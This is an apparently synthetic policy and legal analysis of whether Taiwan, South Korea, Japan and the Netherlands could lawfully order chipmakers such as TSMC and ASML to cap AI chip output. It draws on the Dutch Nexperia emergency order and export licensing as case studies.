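# Government power over chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands: could these states order less output?

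## What a limit on AI chip production would ask of four governments

An output cap on AI chips is an agreed limit on how many of these chips, or the wafers, memory and machines needed to make them, companies may produce in a given period. AI chips are processors built for the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Some researchers who fear that very capable AI could escape human control want governments to slow its development. They focus on hardware because a leading model needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few factories can make. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are each home to a part of that supply chain that would be very hard to replace.

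Ministers in Taipei, Seoul, Tokyo and The Hague would therefore have to carry out a treaty that capped output. The companies are mostly privately owned, foreigners hold large parts of them, and in Taiwan and South Korea one or two chip stocks make up close to half of the national stock market. Whether a cap would make anyone safer is a separate question from whether these governments could lawfully order less output and whether their parliaments, companies, shareholders and workers would accept it.

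### The steps in making an AI chip

An AI chip begins as a design, usually by the American company Nvidia. The designer sends it to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light, and project a circuit pattern onto it. They then etch the pattern into the surface or lay new material on top. These steps repeat many times until the wafer carries a grid of finished chips. Japan's main role is to supply the materials and machines for this process. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists it as a leading source of wafers, chemicals, photoresists, substrates and manufacturing equipment. Tokyo Electron, the best-known Japanese equipment maker, builds machines for coating and etching.

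Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the foundry that uses them for nearly all AI work, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the calculating, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

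A logic chip is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor. Three firms make it: SK hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory on a single base. TSMC dominates this too, with a technique called CoWoS. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

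How quickly a limit took effect would depend on where in this chain it applied. If Korean firms shipped less high-bandwidth memory, or TSMC packaged fewer chips, the supply of finished AI chips would probably shrink within months. If ASML sold fewer lithography machines, the machines already installed would keep printing chips, and only the growth of capacity would slow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter about sales of equipment than about sales of chips, because an AI chip lasts a few years while the equipment can make chips for many years.

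A cap would also have to distinguish AI chips from many other products. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, with a yearly capacity of more than 17 million wafers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable, because current AI chips have distinctively large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Applying a Taiwanese order to TSMC's factories in Arizona, Japan and the Chinese city of Nanjing would be harder, because those factories are also subject to other governments' laws.

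### What the proposals ask for

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the plainest version of a cap. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip, coordinate their limits through an international agreement or an alliance of producing states, and give each domestic manufacturer a quota. A company would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. A company that cheated could lose its licence, be fined, or lose access to lithography tools and design software. Inspectors would compare a log of every wafer batch with the factory's actual output and shipments.

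Al Ramiah and colleagues offer three models for limiting chip production: the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, OPEC's oil quotas, and the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. None of them is much like ordering a listed company to leave part of a lawful factory idle. American law forbids making controlled drugs without a registration, so a drug quota permits production that would otherwise be illegal, but chipmakers need no permission to run more wafers. OPEC's members mostly own their main oil companies. The 1933 act paid farmers to plant less, and the US Supreme Court struck down its central provisions in *United States v. Butler* (1936) because Congress lacked the constitutional authority to enact them.

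Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose less strict controls on chips as part of a much broader plan. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would let chip production continue, with an international technical body tracking every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that the body cannot track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking is possible. The coalition's Executive Council could also limit total annual production. The limit should leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion, and is meant to stop any country from building up a reserve that would let it race ahead after quitting the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new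 AI chips only as the alternative if tracking chips and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. It could admit others, including states with particular leverage over AI, but none of the four producing countries would have a seat at the start. Taiwan might not sign the agreement, because Beijing claims the island and few states recognise it. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government could then have to hold its most important company to a limit that Beijing had helped to set, which would be a lot to ask of any elected leaders there.

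Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in July 2026 and found production caps in only two, Al Ramiah's and Scher's. They adopt the rule that factories that cannot be tracked must halt. They also reason that governments could, in the worst case, stop all production of new AI chips, because there are so few fabrication plants, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers.

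That argument is about technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten state that they do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Al Ramiah and colleagues assign the licensing to national regulators without naming a law that would let a regulator in Taipei or Seoul do it. The domestic examples that Scher and colleagues give alongside their articles on chips are American: the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, the changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and the constitutional rule that the government may take private property if it pays for it. Both treaties required Congress to legislate. An earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), concentrates on how states could check on each other and mostly leaves out domestic regulation.

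The literature explains well how to verify that a factory is obeying a cap, but it hardly addresses who could give the factory the order. Having few producers makes a cap easier to monitor, but it also makes each company more important to its home economy.

### Who owns the companies

TSMC's ownership, for example, is spread across foreign investors and several governments. Foreign investors held around 68 per cent of the company in early December 2026, the lowest level since 2005, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026). In its annual report for 2025, TSMC (2026) lists 20.49 per cent of its shares as backing for depositary receipts, certificates that let investors trade the stock in New York. The National Development Fund, which belongs to Taiwan's cabinet, has 6.38 per cent and a seat on the board. The report also lists the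 governments of Singapore, with 2.08 per cent, and Norway, with 1.81 per cent held through its central bank.

The Taiwanese state is thus a large shareholder in TSMC but does not come close to controlling it. It also earns money from the company's growth. When the board raised the quarterly dividend to NT$9 a share in November 2026, the fund stood to receive an estimated NT$14.9 billion or so, according to the Taiwanese news report *驚喜！台積電董事會拍板五議案、季配息拉升至9元 認購OpenAI特別股* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

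The companies' weight in their home stock markets is even more striking. TSMC alone made up 45.05 per cent of the value of Taiwan's stock market on 24 February 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC accounts for over 10% of Taiex turnover Tuesday*, 2026). Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made up nearly half of South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, that spring (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Undated entries in the table are approximate and show only the pattern of ownership.

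| Company | Part in AI chips | Foreign ownership | State holding | Weight in the home stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Logic chips, packaging | About 68% (December 2026, The Straits Times) | 6.38% and a board seat (December 2025, TSMC) | 45.05% of market value (February 2026, Focus Taiwan) |
| Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Memory, some logic chips | Roughly half | Minority stake through the public pension fund | Nearly half of the KOSPI together with SK hynix (spring 2026, Tom's Hardware) |
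| SK hynix (South Korea) | Memory | Roughly half | Minority stake through the public pension fund | See Samsung Electronics |
| ASML (Netherlands) | EUV lithography machines | Most of the shares | None | Largest company on the Amsterdam exchange |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Coating and etching machines | Substantial | No direct stake | Among the heaviest stocks in the Nikkei 225 |
| Rapidus (Japan) | New foundry for advanced logic chips | Small; eight Japanese companies founded it | Shares, including a golden share | Unlisted |

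A cap would not necessarily ruin these shareholders. When supply is tight, producers can charge more for each unit, which is how oil exporters profit from quotas. TSMC is well placed to do the same. The market researcher TrendForce put its share of the foundry market at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company reportedly plans to raise prices, according to finanzen.at's *Taiwan Semiconductor Has No Real Rival* (2026), an investor article. But the share price already reflects years of expected growth. Analysts' estimates of TSMC's earnings over the coming twelve months nearly doubled in a year, as The Straits Times notes. Even a cap that froze output at today's level would upset those expectations, and a deep cut lasting for years would cost shareholders far more than higher prices could recover.

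### The powers a government might use

The most familiar power over chips is the export licence, the government permission a company needs to send listed goods or technology abroad. It restricts foreign sales but not production, as a recent Taiwanese plan illustrates. In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime. In the same week TSMC announced a 51 per cent rise in quarterly sales and forecast growth of 61 per cent for the next quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs On AI* reported.

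The two announcements are compatible. Customers in mainland China brought in 7 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that opposes the controls. TSMC also expected demand for AI chips to exceed supply through 2027, Tom's Hardware reported, so it can sell a chip barred from Shanghai to a buyer in Texas without cutting output. Export licensing would reduce production only if the government refused licences for nearly every destination and unsold chips piled up. Even then, officials would be limiting production with a law meant to control where goods are sent.

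A direct way to limit chip output is a production order, which is a binding government instruction to a company about what or how much it makes. In its simplest form, an output cap is a production order that sets a maximum. Governments that hold such powers have usually wanted them to increase the supply of something scarce.

A state can also act through shares. An ordinary stake carries votes in proportion to its size, so Taiwan's 6.38 per cent of TSMC gives the government a voice on the board but too few shares to win a contested vote alone. A golden share is stronger because it lets its holder, usually a state, veto specified company decisions. Japan's government has one in Rapidus. But a veto is better suited to stopping a merger or a sale of technology than to running a factory, and a golden share would help with a cap only if it covered production plans or new plants.

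An emergency decree is an order that ministers issue under a crisis law, without a new vote in parliament. Decrees are fast, as the Dutch government showed when it used an old emergency law against the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Passing a new statute that allows the government to cap production is the slowest option, but it is the only one that can set the size of the cap, its duration and the payment to the companies without stretching the wording of a law written for something else.

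### Four questions for every law

Whether any of these powers could support a cap depends on what the law lets the state order, for what purpose, for how long, and with what compensation and court review. A power to forbid a sale, demand information or keep a factory open is not a power to order less output. A court can annul an order that serves an aim outside the statute, so a law against shortages would be a weak basis for an order that creates one. Duration may be the hardest test, because Scher and colleagues want a halt to dangerous AI development that could last for decades, and emergency powers generally suit crises of weeks or months.

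The constitutions of all four states protect private property, so a cap on chip output could require compensation. Japan's allows the state to take property for public use if it pays just compensation. South Korea's also promises compensation for restrictions on property, though its courts do not require payment for every regulation. The Netherlands is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the possessions of companies as well as people. Under a cap, the owner would keep the factory but could not use all of it. Judges would have to decide whether that is ordinary regulation, which companies normally bear at their own cost, or close enough to a taking that the public must pay. Foreign ownership makes payment harder to defend at home. Foreign investors hold 68 per cent of TSMC, so about NT$68 of every NT$100 that Taiwanese taxpayers paid the company would ultimately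 benefit investors abroad. If the government refused to pay, however, those investors could sell their shares and demand a higher return before investing in the country again.

Foreign shareholders may also have a remedy that local ones lack. In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor claims damages from a government under a treaty, before arbitrators instead of national courts. Such treaties commonly require fair treatment and compensation for expropriation, including measures that leave the owner in place but destroy most of an investment's value. Many count shares as an investment, so a fund with a small stake can bring a claim even when the company itself would rather avoid a dispute with its government. The arbitrators normally award money and don't overturn the law. A government can answer that it regulated in good faith for the public good, or rely on an exception for essential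 security where the treaty has one, and it may well win. American investors can bring such claims against South Korea under the two countries' free trade agreement, but no comparable treaty covers them in Japan or the Netherlands. If the United States helped lead a coalition that capped chip output, it could agree with South Korea, in the same negotiation, to rule out claims by American investors over the cap.

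## The Dutch emergency order against the chipmaker Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to restrict what the chipmaker Nexperia could do with its own factories, money and know-how. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. It makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, so the order did not affect the supply of AI chips. But the same law applies to ASML, and a minister who wanted to limit how many lithography machines ASML builds would probably consider this law first.

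### What the Goods Availability Act allows

Dutch ministers proposed the law, now called the Goods Availability Act (*Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*), during the Korean War. They could already requisition goods for a war effort, but then the state had to pay for the goods and look after them. In their explanatory memorandum to the lower house of parliament (*Memorie van Toelichting*), they asked for a lighter power. Owners would keep their goods, and the state would make sure that nobody used them up or let them decay before the country needed them. The act is still in force, although the ministers expected it to last only a short time because they planned to fold it into a new requisition law.

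The official text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), covers goods of every kind, including land, buildings and intangible property. A minister can give an order to anyone who owns, holds or uses such goods. Article 2 allows four kinds of order.

| Article 2(1) | What the minister may order | Possible use at ASML |
|---|---|---|
| a | Make no changes to a good, its condition, its location or its use without a written permit | Keep production lines and designs in the Netherlands |
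| b | Make the changes that the order describes, or let the minister make them | Refit a production line |
| c | Consume or process no goods without a written permit | Stop building parts into new machines until a permit arrives |
| d | Maintain a good properly | Keep equipment in working order |

The power over processing in (c) matters most for an output cap. On the act's wording, a minister could forbid ASML to build mirrors and light sources into new machines without a permit, and then grant permits for only a fixed number of machines a year. According to the memorandum, however, a minister cannot use Article 2 to order anyone to process goods.

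Parliament has changed who may use the act and when. In 1952 any minister could give an order in case of war, the threat of war or related exceptional circumstances, provided the minister of Economic Affairs agreed. Under Staatsblad's *Wet van 4 februari 1988 tot wijziging van een aantal wetten* (1988), ministers needed a royal decree (a formal government decision signed by the monarch) before giving an order. Staatsblad's *Invoeringswet Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden* (1996) removed that requirement. Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 december 2004 tot modernisering noodwetgeving Verkeer en Waterstaat* (2004) replaced the reference to exceptional circumstances with "ter voorbereiding op noodsituaties" (in preparation for emergencies), the wording the ministry relied on in 2025. A single minister can therefore act before an emergency begins, without a decree or a vote in parliament.

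An order may also require action outside the Netherlands. The memorandum's example is a cargo that has already reached a foreign port, where the order would take effect with the local government's help. A Dutch minister can thus instruct a Dutch company about a factory in Asia, but if the factory's managers refuse, the minister needs the authorities there to enforce the order.

The state has stronger means inside the country. Under the 1952 text, deliberately breaking an order carries up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders, and breaking one through carelessness carries up to six months or 10,000 guilders. When a company breaks an order, the state prosecutes the people who gave the instruction or were in charge. The guilder amounts are obsolete, and fines of that size would hardly affect a chipmaker. Article 8 would be a greater threat because it lets the minister undo a violation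 at the company's expense, using the company's own equipment, and requires its staff to help.

Under Article 5 of the act as enacted, the state compensates holders of goods for damage caused by an order, following rules that the government sets by decree. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, a special commission decides, and its decision cannot be appealed. The ministers of 1952 thought this fair because keeping goods available can cost an owner a lot even when the state takes no property. This would help ASML if the government capped its output, because the company would have to prove only its loss, not that the cap amounted to a taking. For a company of ASML's size, that loss could come to billions of euros a year. The government could try to limit payments through its compensation rules, but the act itself requires it to pay.

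Article 2 sets no maximum duration for an order. An order can contain provisions about time, but the 1952 text does not set a date on which it lapses or require parliament to renew it.

### Whether a minister could use the act to cap output

One argument for using the act this way is that Article 2 covers the processing of any good and lets the minister judge whether an order is necessary. Suppose the government feared a crisis that would cut off the supply of mirrors for lithography machines. It could order ASML to stop putting mirrors into new machines, so that enough remained as spare parts for the machines chipmakers already run. The order would keep goods available in the ordinary sense of the phrase, while reducing the output of new machines.

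The ministry already reads the act more broadly than the ministers of 1952, who were thinking of supplies for a war. On the day of the Nexperia order, Karremans put a unit of his ministry in charge of supervising compliance. In the note to that decision, Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), he wrote that he expected his ministry's orders to concern economic security, as a part of national security, and mostly to target companies. If the government can use the act to protect Europe's economic security, a government lawyer might argue that it can also use the act to protect the country from dangerous AI.

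A cap would have the opposite purpose, however, and Article 3:3 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act forbids authorities to use a power for any purpose other than the one for which they received it. The spare-parts argument would not get around this for long, because once ASML had set aside enough mirrors, the minister would have no reason under the emergency act to refuse a permit. If the Netherlands had just joined a treaty to limit AI hardware, ASML's lawyers could also cite the treaty as evidence of the cap's real purpose.

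This objection seems the better argument. A court might accept a few weeks' freeze on scarce parts, especially if the minister could point to a likely shortage, but it would probably annul a cap meant to last for years. The act could at most give the government a little time to pass a proper law, and the state would owe compensation for that period too.

### The Distribution Act of 1939

An older law, the Distribution Act, comes closer to controlling output directly. Parliament passed it a few weeks before the Second World War so that the government could ration scarce goods. Article 6 of *Wet van 24 juni 1939* (1939) lets the minister forbid people to use or process rationed goods for particular purposes. If the minister rationed silicon wafers, Article 6 would allow a ban on making them into AI chips. Part of the act's stated purpose is the safety of civilians, which fits a cap on AI hardware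 somewhat better than the purpose of the 1952 act does. A judge would still have to accept that limiting production is a way of distributing goods.

Parliament added a duty to produce in 2004. Under Article 10a the minister can require a company to make a stated quantity of goods within a stated time and deliver them to the state or to another buyer. The buyer pays the legal or usual price. This is a production order in the full sense, but it sets a minimum level of output.

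Neither article is in force. *Bevoegdhedenschema 9* (ten Dam, Daniels and Brainich, 2025), a handbook of emergency powers from the Netherlands Institute for Public Safety, explains that this is partly due to a drafting mistake. When parliament changed the act in 1997, it accidentally kept two separate steps, so the government had to bring the emergency articles into force and then activate them. Parliament repaired the text in 2004, but as of April 2025 the government had not brought the repaired articles into force, so it would still need to take both steps.

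Activation would also involve parliament. After a royal decree on the prime minister's proposal, the government must immediately send the lower house a bill on whether the powers should continue, and must switch them off if parliament rejects it. This is slower than the 1952 act, under which Karremans could act alone. But a minister would need a majority in parliament sooner or later for a cap that might last decades, and under the 1939 procedure he or she would at least find out early whether there was one.

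### The order and the minister's reasons

Karremans explained his decision to the lower house seven weeks after he took it, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Nexperia makes its chips in two stages. Factories in Germany and Britain print the circuits on silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test. Neither stage can work without the other, and Karremans regarded this as a protection for Europe.

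Karremans believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was about to end it. According to the minister, Zhang, who also founded Wingtech, was improperly moving equipment, money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that he controlled and largely owned. There were also plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once the transfer had gone far enough. Karremans also said that Nexperia was the last producer with capacity in Europe for "legacy" chips, the relatively simple kind that carmakers buy in huge numbers.

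The order put changes to Nexperia's means of production under the minister's supervision. He could block decisions that might damage its production capacity, its knowledge or its survival as a business, and according to the Government of the Netherlands (2025), he could also reverse them. Wingtech told its investors that the order covered the whole Nexperia group and ran for one year. The state owned none of the company and appointed no managers. Karremans compared the state's role to that of a supervisor and rejected many newspapers' description of the order as a seizure.

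The minister also told the house that he had designed the order so that regular production in all of Nexperia's factories worldwide, and all of its exports, could and must continue. In terms of Article 2, he seems to have prohibited unapproved changes without using the power over processing. The act's most prominent modern use is therefore a weak precedent for a cap, because the minister restricted a chipmaker to protect its output and treated uninterrupted production as a condition of the order being acceptable.

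### China's export block and the suspension

On 4 October 2025 the Chinese government imposed an export control aimed at Nexperia alone, which required the company's Chinese plants to get a licence for deliveries to customers. Nobody knew how the licensing would work, applications took a long time, and customers began to run out of chips. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was looking for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

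The company also split in October, when its Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reported that headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese side complained that headquarters had interrupted its wafer supply. Karremans had the legal power to give orders about goods abroad, but he could not enforce such orders at the Chinese plants without Beijing's help.

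The dispute eased after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October. On 1 November the United States and China announced that companies could apply for exemptions from the export control. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, fifty days after he had issued it. He explained that China now seemed to be granting permits, that Nexperia showed no sign of returning to the conduct that had alarmed him, and that Dutch diplomats had learned a suspension would help the talks with Beijing. Nexperia still has to tell the minister when it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites.

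China could retaliate because it controlled a later step in making the same product. Other countries have similar leverage over ASML, which depends on foreign suppliers for essential parts and on foreign customers for nearly all its sales. If China had agreed to a cap, it would have less reason to punish the Netherlands for enforcing one. The danger of retaliation would then come from any powerful state outside the agreement that wanted more chips.

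### The Enterprise Chamber's separate case

The Enterprise Chamber, rather than the order, removed Zhang from his post, in a case that Nexperia's own directors brought. The chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. In what Dutch law calls an inquiry procedure, people with a stake in a company ask the chamber to investigate its management. If the judges see well-founded reasons to doubt that management, they can impose measures for the duration of the case.

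Several directors started such a procedure on 1 October 2025, the day after the minister's order. The Dutch state and Nexperia's works council joined as interested parties, the state in order to explain the order. That month the chamber suspended Zhang as a director, appointed an outside director with a decisive vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. Its provisional reasons included conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to the company's finances and improper attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors. Karremans maintained that these measures were legally separate from his order.

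The chamber's measures have certainly lasted longer. On 11 February 2026 it ordered a full investigation and kept them in place. The judges found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. They also saw indications that a director had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation, under the threat of coming sanctions, and that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reported that the investigation covers Wingtech's conduct since October 2025 as well as the former management. The chamber will use the findings to decide whether there was mismanagement and whether to impose final measures, such as dismissing directors and annulling company decisions.

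In November 2026, at Nexperia's request, the chamber also ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Its shares closed 8.6 per cent lower on 16 November and had by then lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

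| Date | Minister of Economic Affairs | Enterprise Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Issues the order | |
| October 2025 | Order in force | Suspends Zhang, appoints a director, places the shares under an administrator |
| 19 November 2025 | Suspends the order, keeps the duty to report | Measures continue |
| 11 February 2026 | | Orders an investigation, keeps the measures |
| November 2026 | | Adds restrictions on Wingtech |

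Wingtech thus lost control of Nexperia mainly through company law, which a government could not use to cap output. The chamber intervened because it doubted that Nexperia's managers were serving the company, whereas a cap would require managers to do something that plainly hurts the company. If ASML's board cut production to please a minister, without a binding order, shareholders could try to bring an inquiry procedure against the board.

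### Criticism in parliament

The lower house learned of the order on 14 October, two weeks after Karremans had signed it and ten days after China had responded. It debated the affair on 4 December. By then Karremans, a caretaker minister since the government's fall, had told The Guardian that he "would do it all again". Several members quoted the remark back at him, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*.

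Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt accepted that the minister, Karremans, had needed to step in, but criticised how he had done it. He asked why Karremans had not brought in his European colleagues first and whether he had foreseen what China would do. Dassen also found it almost unimaginable that the United States had played no active part, since American officials had warned in June that Zhang could not stay. Claire Martens-America of the liberal VVD defended the minister, comparing Dassen's approach to asking the neighbourhood chat group for approval while the house is on fire. Dassen replied that the decision had set the whole of European industry on fire.

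Pieter Grinwis of the Christian Union asked whether the ministerial order had been needed at all, given that the Enterprise Chamber had suspended Zhang within days, and why Karremans had kept the order in place for weeks afterwards. He also noted that the order had coincided with an American decision to extend trade restrictions on Wingtech to its subsidiaries. Oualhadj, of the centrist D66, asked whether the order had been proportionate and how the government would avoid scaring off foreign investors. She also said it was ironic that production had faltered after an order meant to protect it.

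Karremans had already answered most of this in his November letter and his ministry's public statement. He argued that without the order, the European half of Nexperia's production would soon have disappeared. The ministry described the order as highly exceptional and aimed only at bad governance in one company, not at another country. The letter largely supports Dassen's complaint about consultation, because Karremans wrote that the intensive contact with European partners began after he had taken the decision, though he added that they broadly supported him. He also gave the chamber's measures as one of his reasons for suspending the order. This gives Grinwis's question some force, because if those measures made the order unnecessary in November, they might have done so in October.

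Members worried about proportionality, foreign investors and retaliation even though the order was meant to keep European factories open. A minister who ordered ASML to build fewer machines would face the same concerns and could not defend the order as protecting the company.

### Wingtech's claims for damages

Wingtech is seeking money in two places. One is a Chinese court, where in May 2026 it sued Nexperia, Nexperia's holding company and equipment arm, and three executives for 8 billion yuan, about $1.19 billion. It accuses the executives of helping to enforce Dutch measures it calls discriminatory. The court, in Dongguan, has not yet tried the case, but it has frozen shares in five Chinese subsidiaries worth 2.14 billion yuan until August 2029. Unless the court lifts the freeze, nobody can settle the dispute before then by dividing up Nexperia's Chinese business. The case also means that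 an executive who obeys a Dutch order may have to answer for it personally in a court abroad.

Wingtech's larger claim, for about $8 billion, is against the Dutch state under the investment treaty that the Netherlands and China signed in 2001. No tribunal has endorsed that figure. Reports differ on whether arbitration has formally begun, probably because the procedure has several stages. An investor first asks the government for an amicable settlement, and announcing a claim or sending a notice of dispute belongs to this stage. If six months pass without a settlement, the investor may take the case to the World Bank's arbitration centre or to a tribunal created for the case. Arbitration begins only when the investor files a formal request, which can happen without any public record if the case goes to a specially created tribunal.

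Wingtech has a reasonable case on some points. It still formally owns Nexperia but has been unable to control it for more than a year, and it can argue that this amounts to expropriation because ownership without control is worth little. The treaty also forbids discriminatory expropriation, and Wingtech can argue that the order's timing, so close to the American restrictions, suggests that Wingtech's nationality mattered.

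The Dutch defence looks stronger on the question of what caused the loss. The minister's order was active for only fifty days and did not apply to the shares. The Enterprise Chamber transferred control to others after Nexperia's own directors had complained. A state can be responsible under a treaty for what its courts do, but tribunals usually require proof of a serious failure of justice, which is hard to show when a court has given a reasoned ruling after a public hearing. Wingtech would therefore want to show that the minister and the directors had worked together. In the debate, Dassen said that a letter from the state's lawyer seemed to contradict the minister's earlier assurance that he had not been involved in the court case.

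Wingtech might win something, but probably far less than $8 billion. That is more than twice the roughly $3.6 billion it paid for Nexperia, and some of the damage came from China's own export control and the revolt of the Chinese subsidiaries. The American funds Elliott and Mason won awards against South Korea over a Samsung merger, but for only a fraction of what they had claimed.

If the Netherlands capped ASML's output, the cause of the loss would be much easier to establish. The government would have ordered the cut openly and for years, and no separate court case would come between the order and the loss. The government would also struggle to present the cap as a general rule, because it would cover only ASML.

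## Dutch export licences and the political weight of ASML

The Dutch government rarely gives chip companies emergency orders, but it has restricted ASML through export licences since 2019. That year it let a licence for an EUV machine bound for China lapse, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. Licences give the government considerable power over ASML because the company's main customers have their factories abroad, in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States.

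### How the licences work

The legal basis is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which covers goods with both civil and military uses. Under the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, an exporter needs authorisation to send anything on a common list, Annex I, out of the EU. EUV machines are on that list. Article 9 lets a member state require a licence for other goods, or ban their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must promptly give the Commission and the other member states its precise reasons, but it does not need their consent.

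The Netherlands used Article 9 in June 2023. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) forbids the export of certain advanced chipmaking equipment without a licence from the trade minister. It applies to deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. Chinese chipmakers depend on DUV.

Whether a DUV machine needs a licence depends on two measurements. The first is the smallest feature it can print, which officials calculate as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in). ASML's immersion machines, which have a film of water between lens and wafer, use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, so the result is about 36 nanometres. Its dry machines have an aperture of about 0.93, so the result is 52 nanometres. The limit is 45 nanometres,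 so it affects only the immersion machines. The second measurement is how precisely the machine places a new pattern on top of an earlier one. The 2023 rule covered machines with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less, which only the newer immersion models achieve.

Ministers have since widened the rules. The trade ministry stressed that the first extension was not an export ban, because officials would assess each application separately (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). A second extension added measuring and inspection equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). The European Commission then put some of the Dutch items on the common EU list, and the Dutch government adjusted its own list in the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*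 (Staatscourant, 2025).

| In force from | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Licence for newer immersion machines and some equipment for depositing materials on wafers |
| September 2024 | Licence for older immersion machines too (placement error up to 2.40 nanometres) |
| 1 April 2025 | Licence for certain measuring and inspection equipment |
| 15 November 2025 | Newer immersion machines move to the EU list; older ones stay on the Dutch list |

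The Dutch list now also includes equipment designed to make an immersion machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour. The government can therefore already influence how much foreign factories produce with machines they own. A cap would need a similar rule, because upgrades can raise chip output without new machines.

An exporter applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the destination, the recipient and the final user. The minister responsible for foreign trade decides, may attach conditions, and may later withdraw the licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. Before committing to a sale, a company can file a trial application on a form from the tax authority, Belastingdienst.

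If the minister refuses a licence, the company normally has six weeks to file an objection, which the ministry considers. It can then appeal to the District Court of North Holland, which hears customs cases, then to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and, on points of law, to the Supreme Court. An administrative court cannot annul the ministerial regulation directly, but a company can argue in its appeal that the regulation is unlawful. Judges generally give ministers wide discretion on foreign policy, so ASML would do better to dispute the limits of the minister's power than how dangerous a customer is.

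### What refusing licences could achieve

Refusing enough export licences would indirectly reduce ASML's output, because the company would not keep building machines that can cost more than 200 million euros each without buyers.

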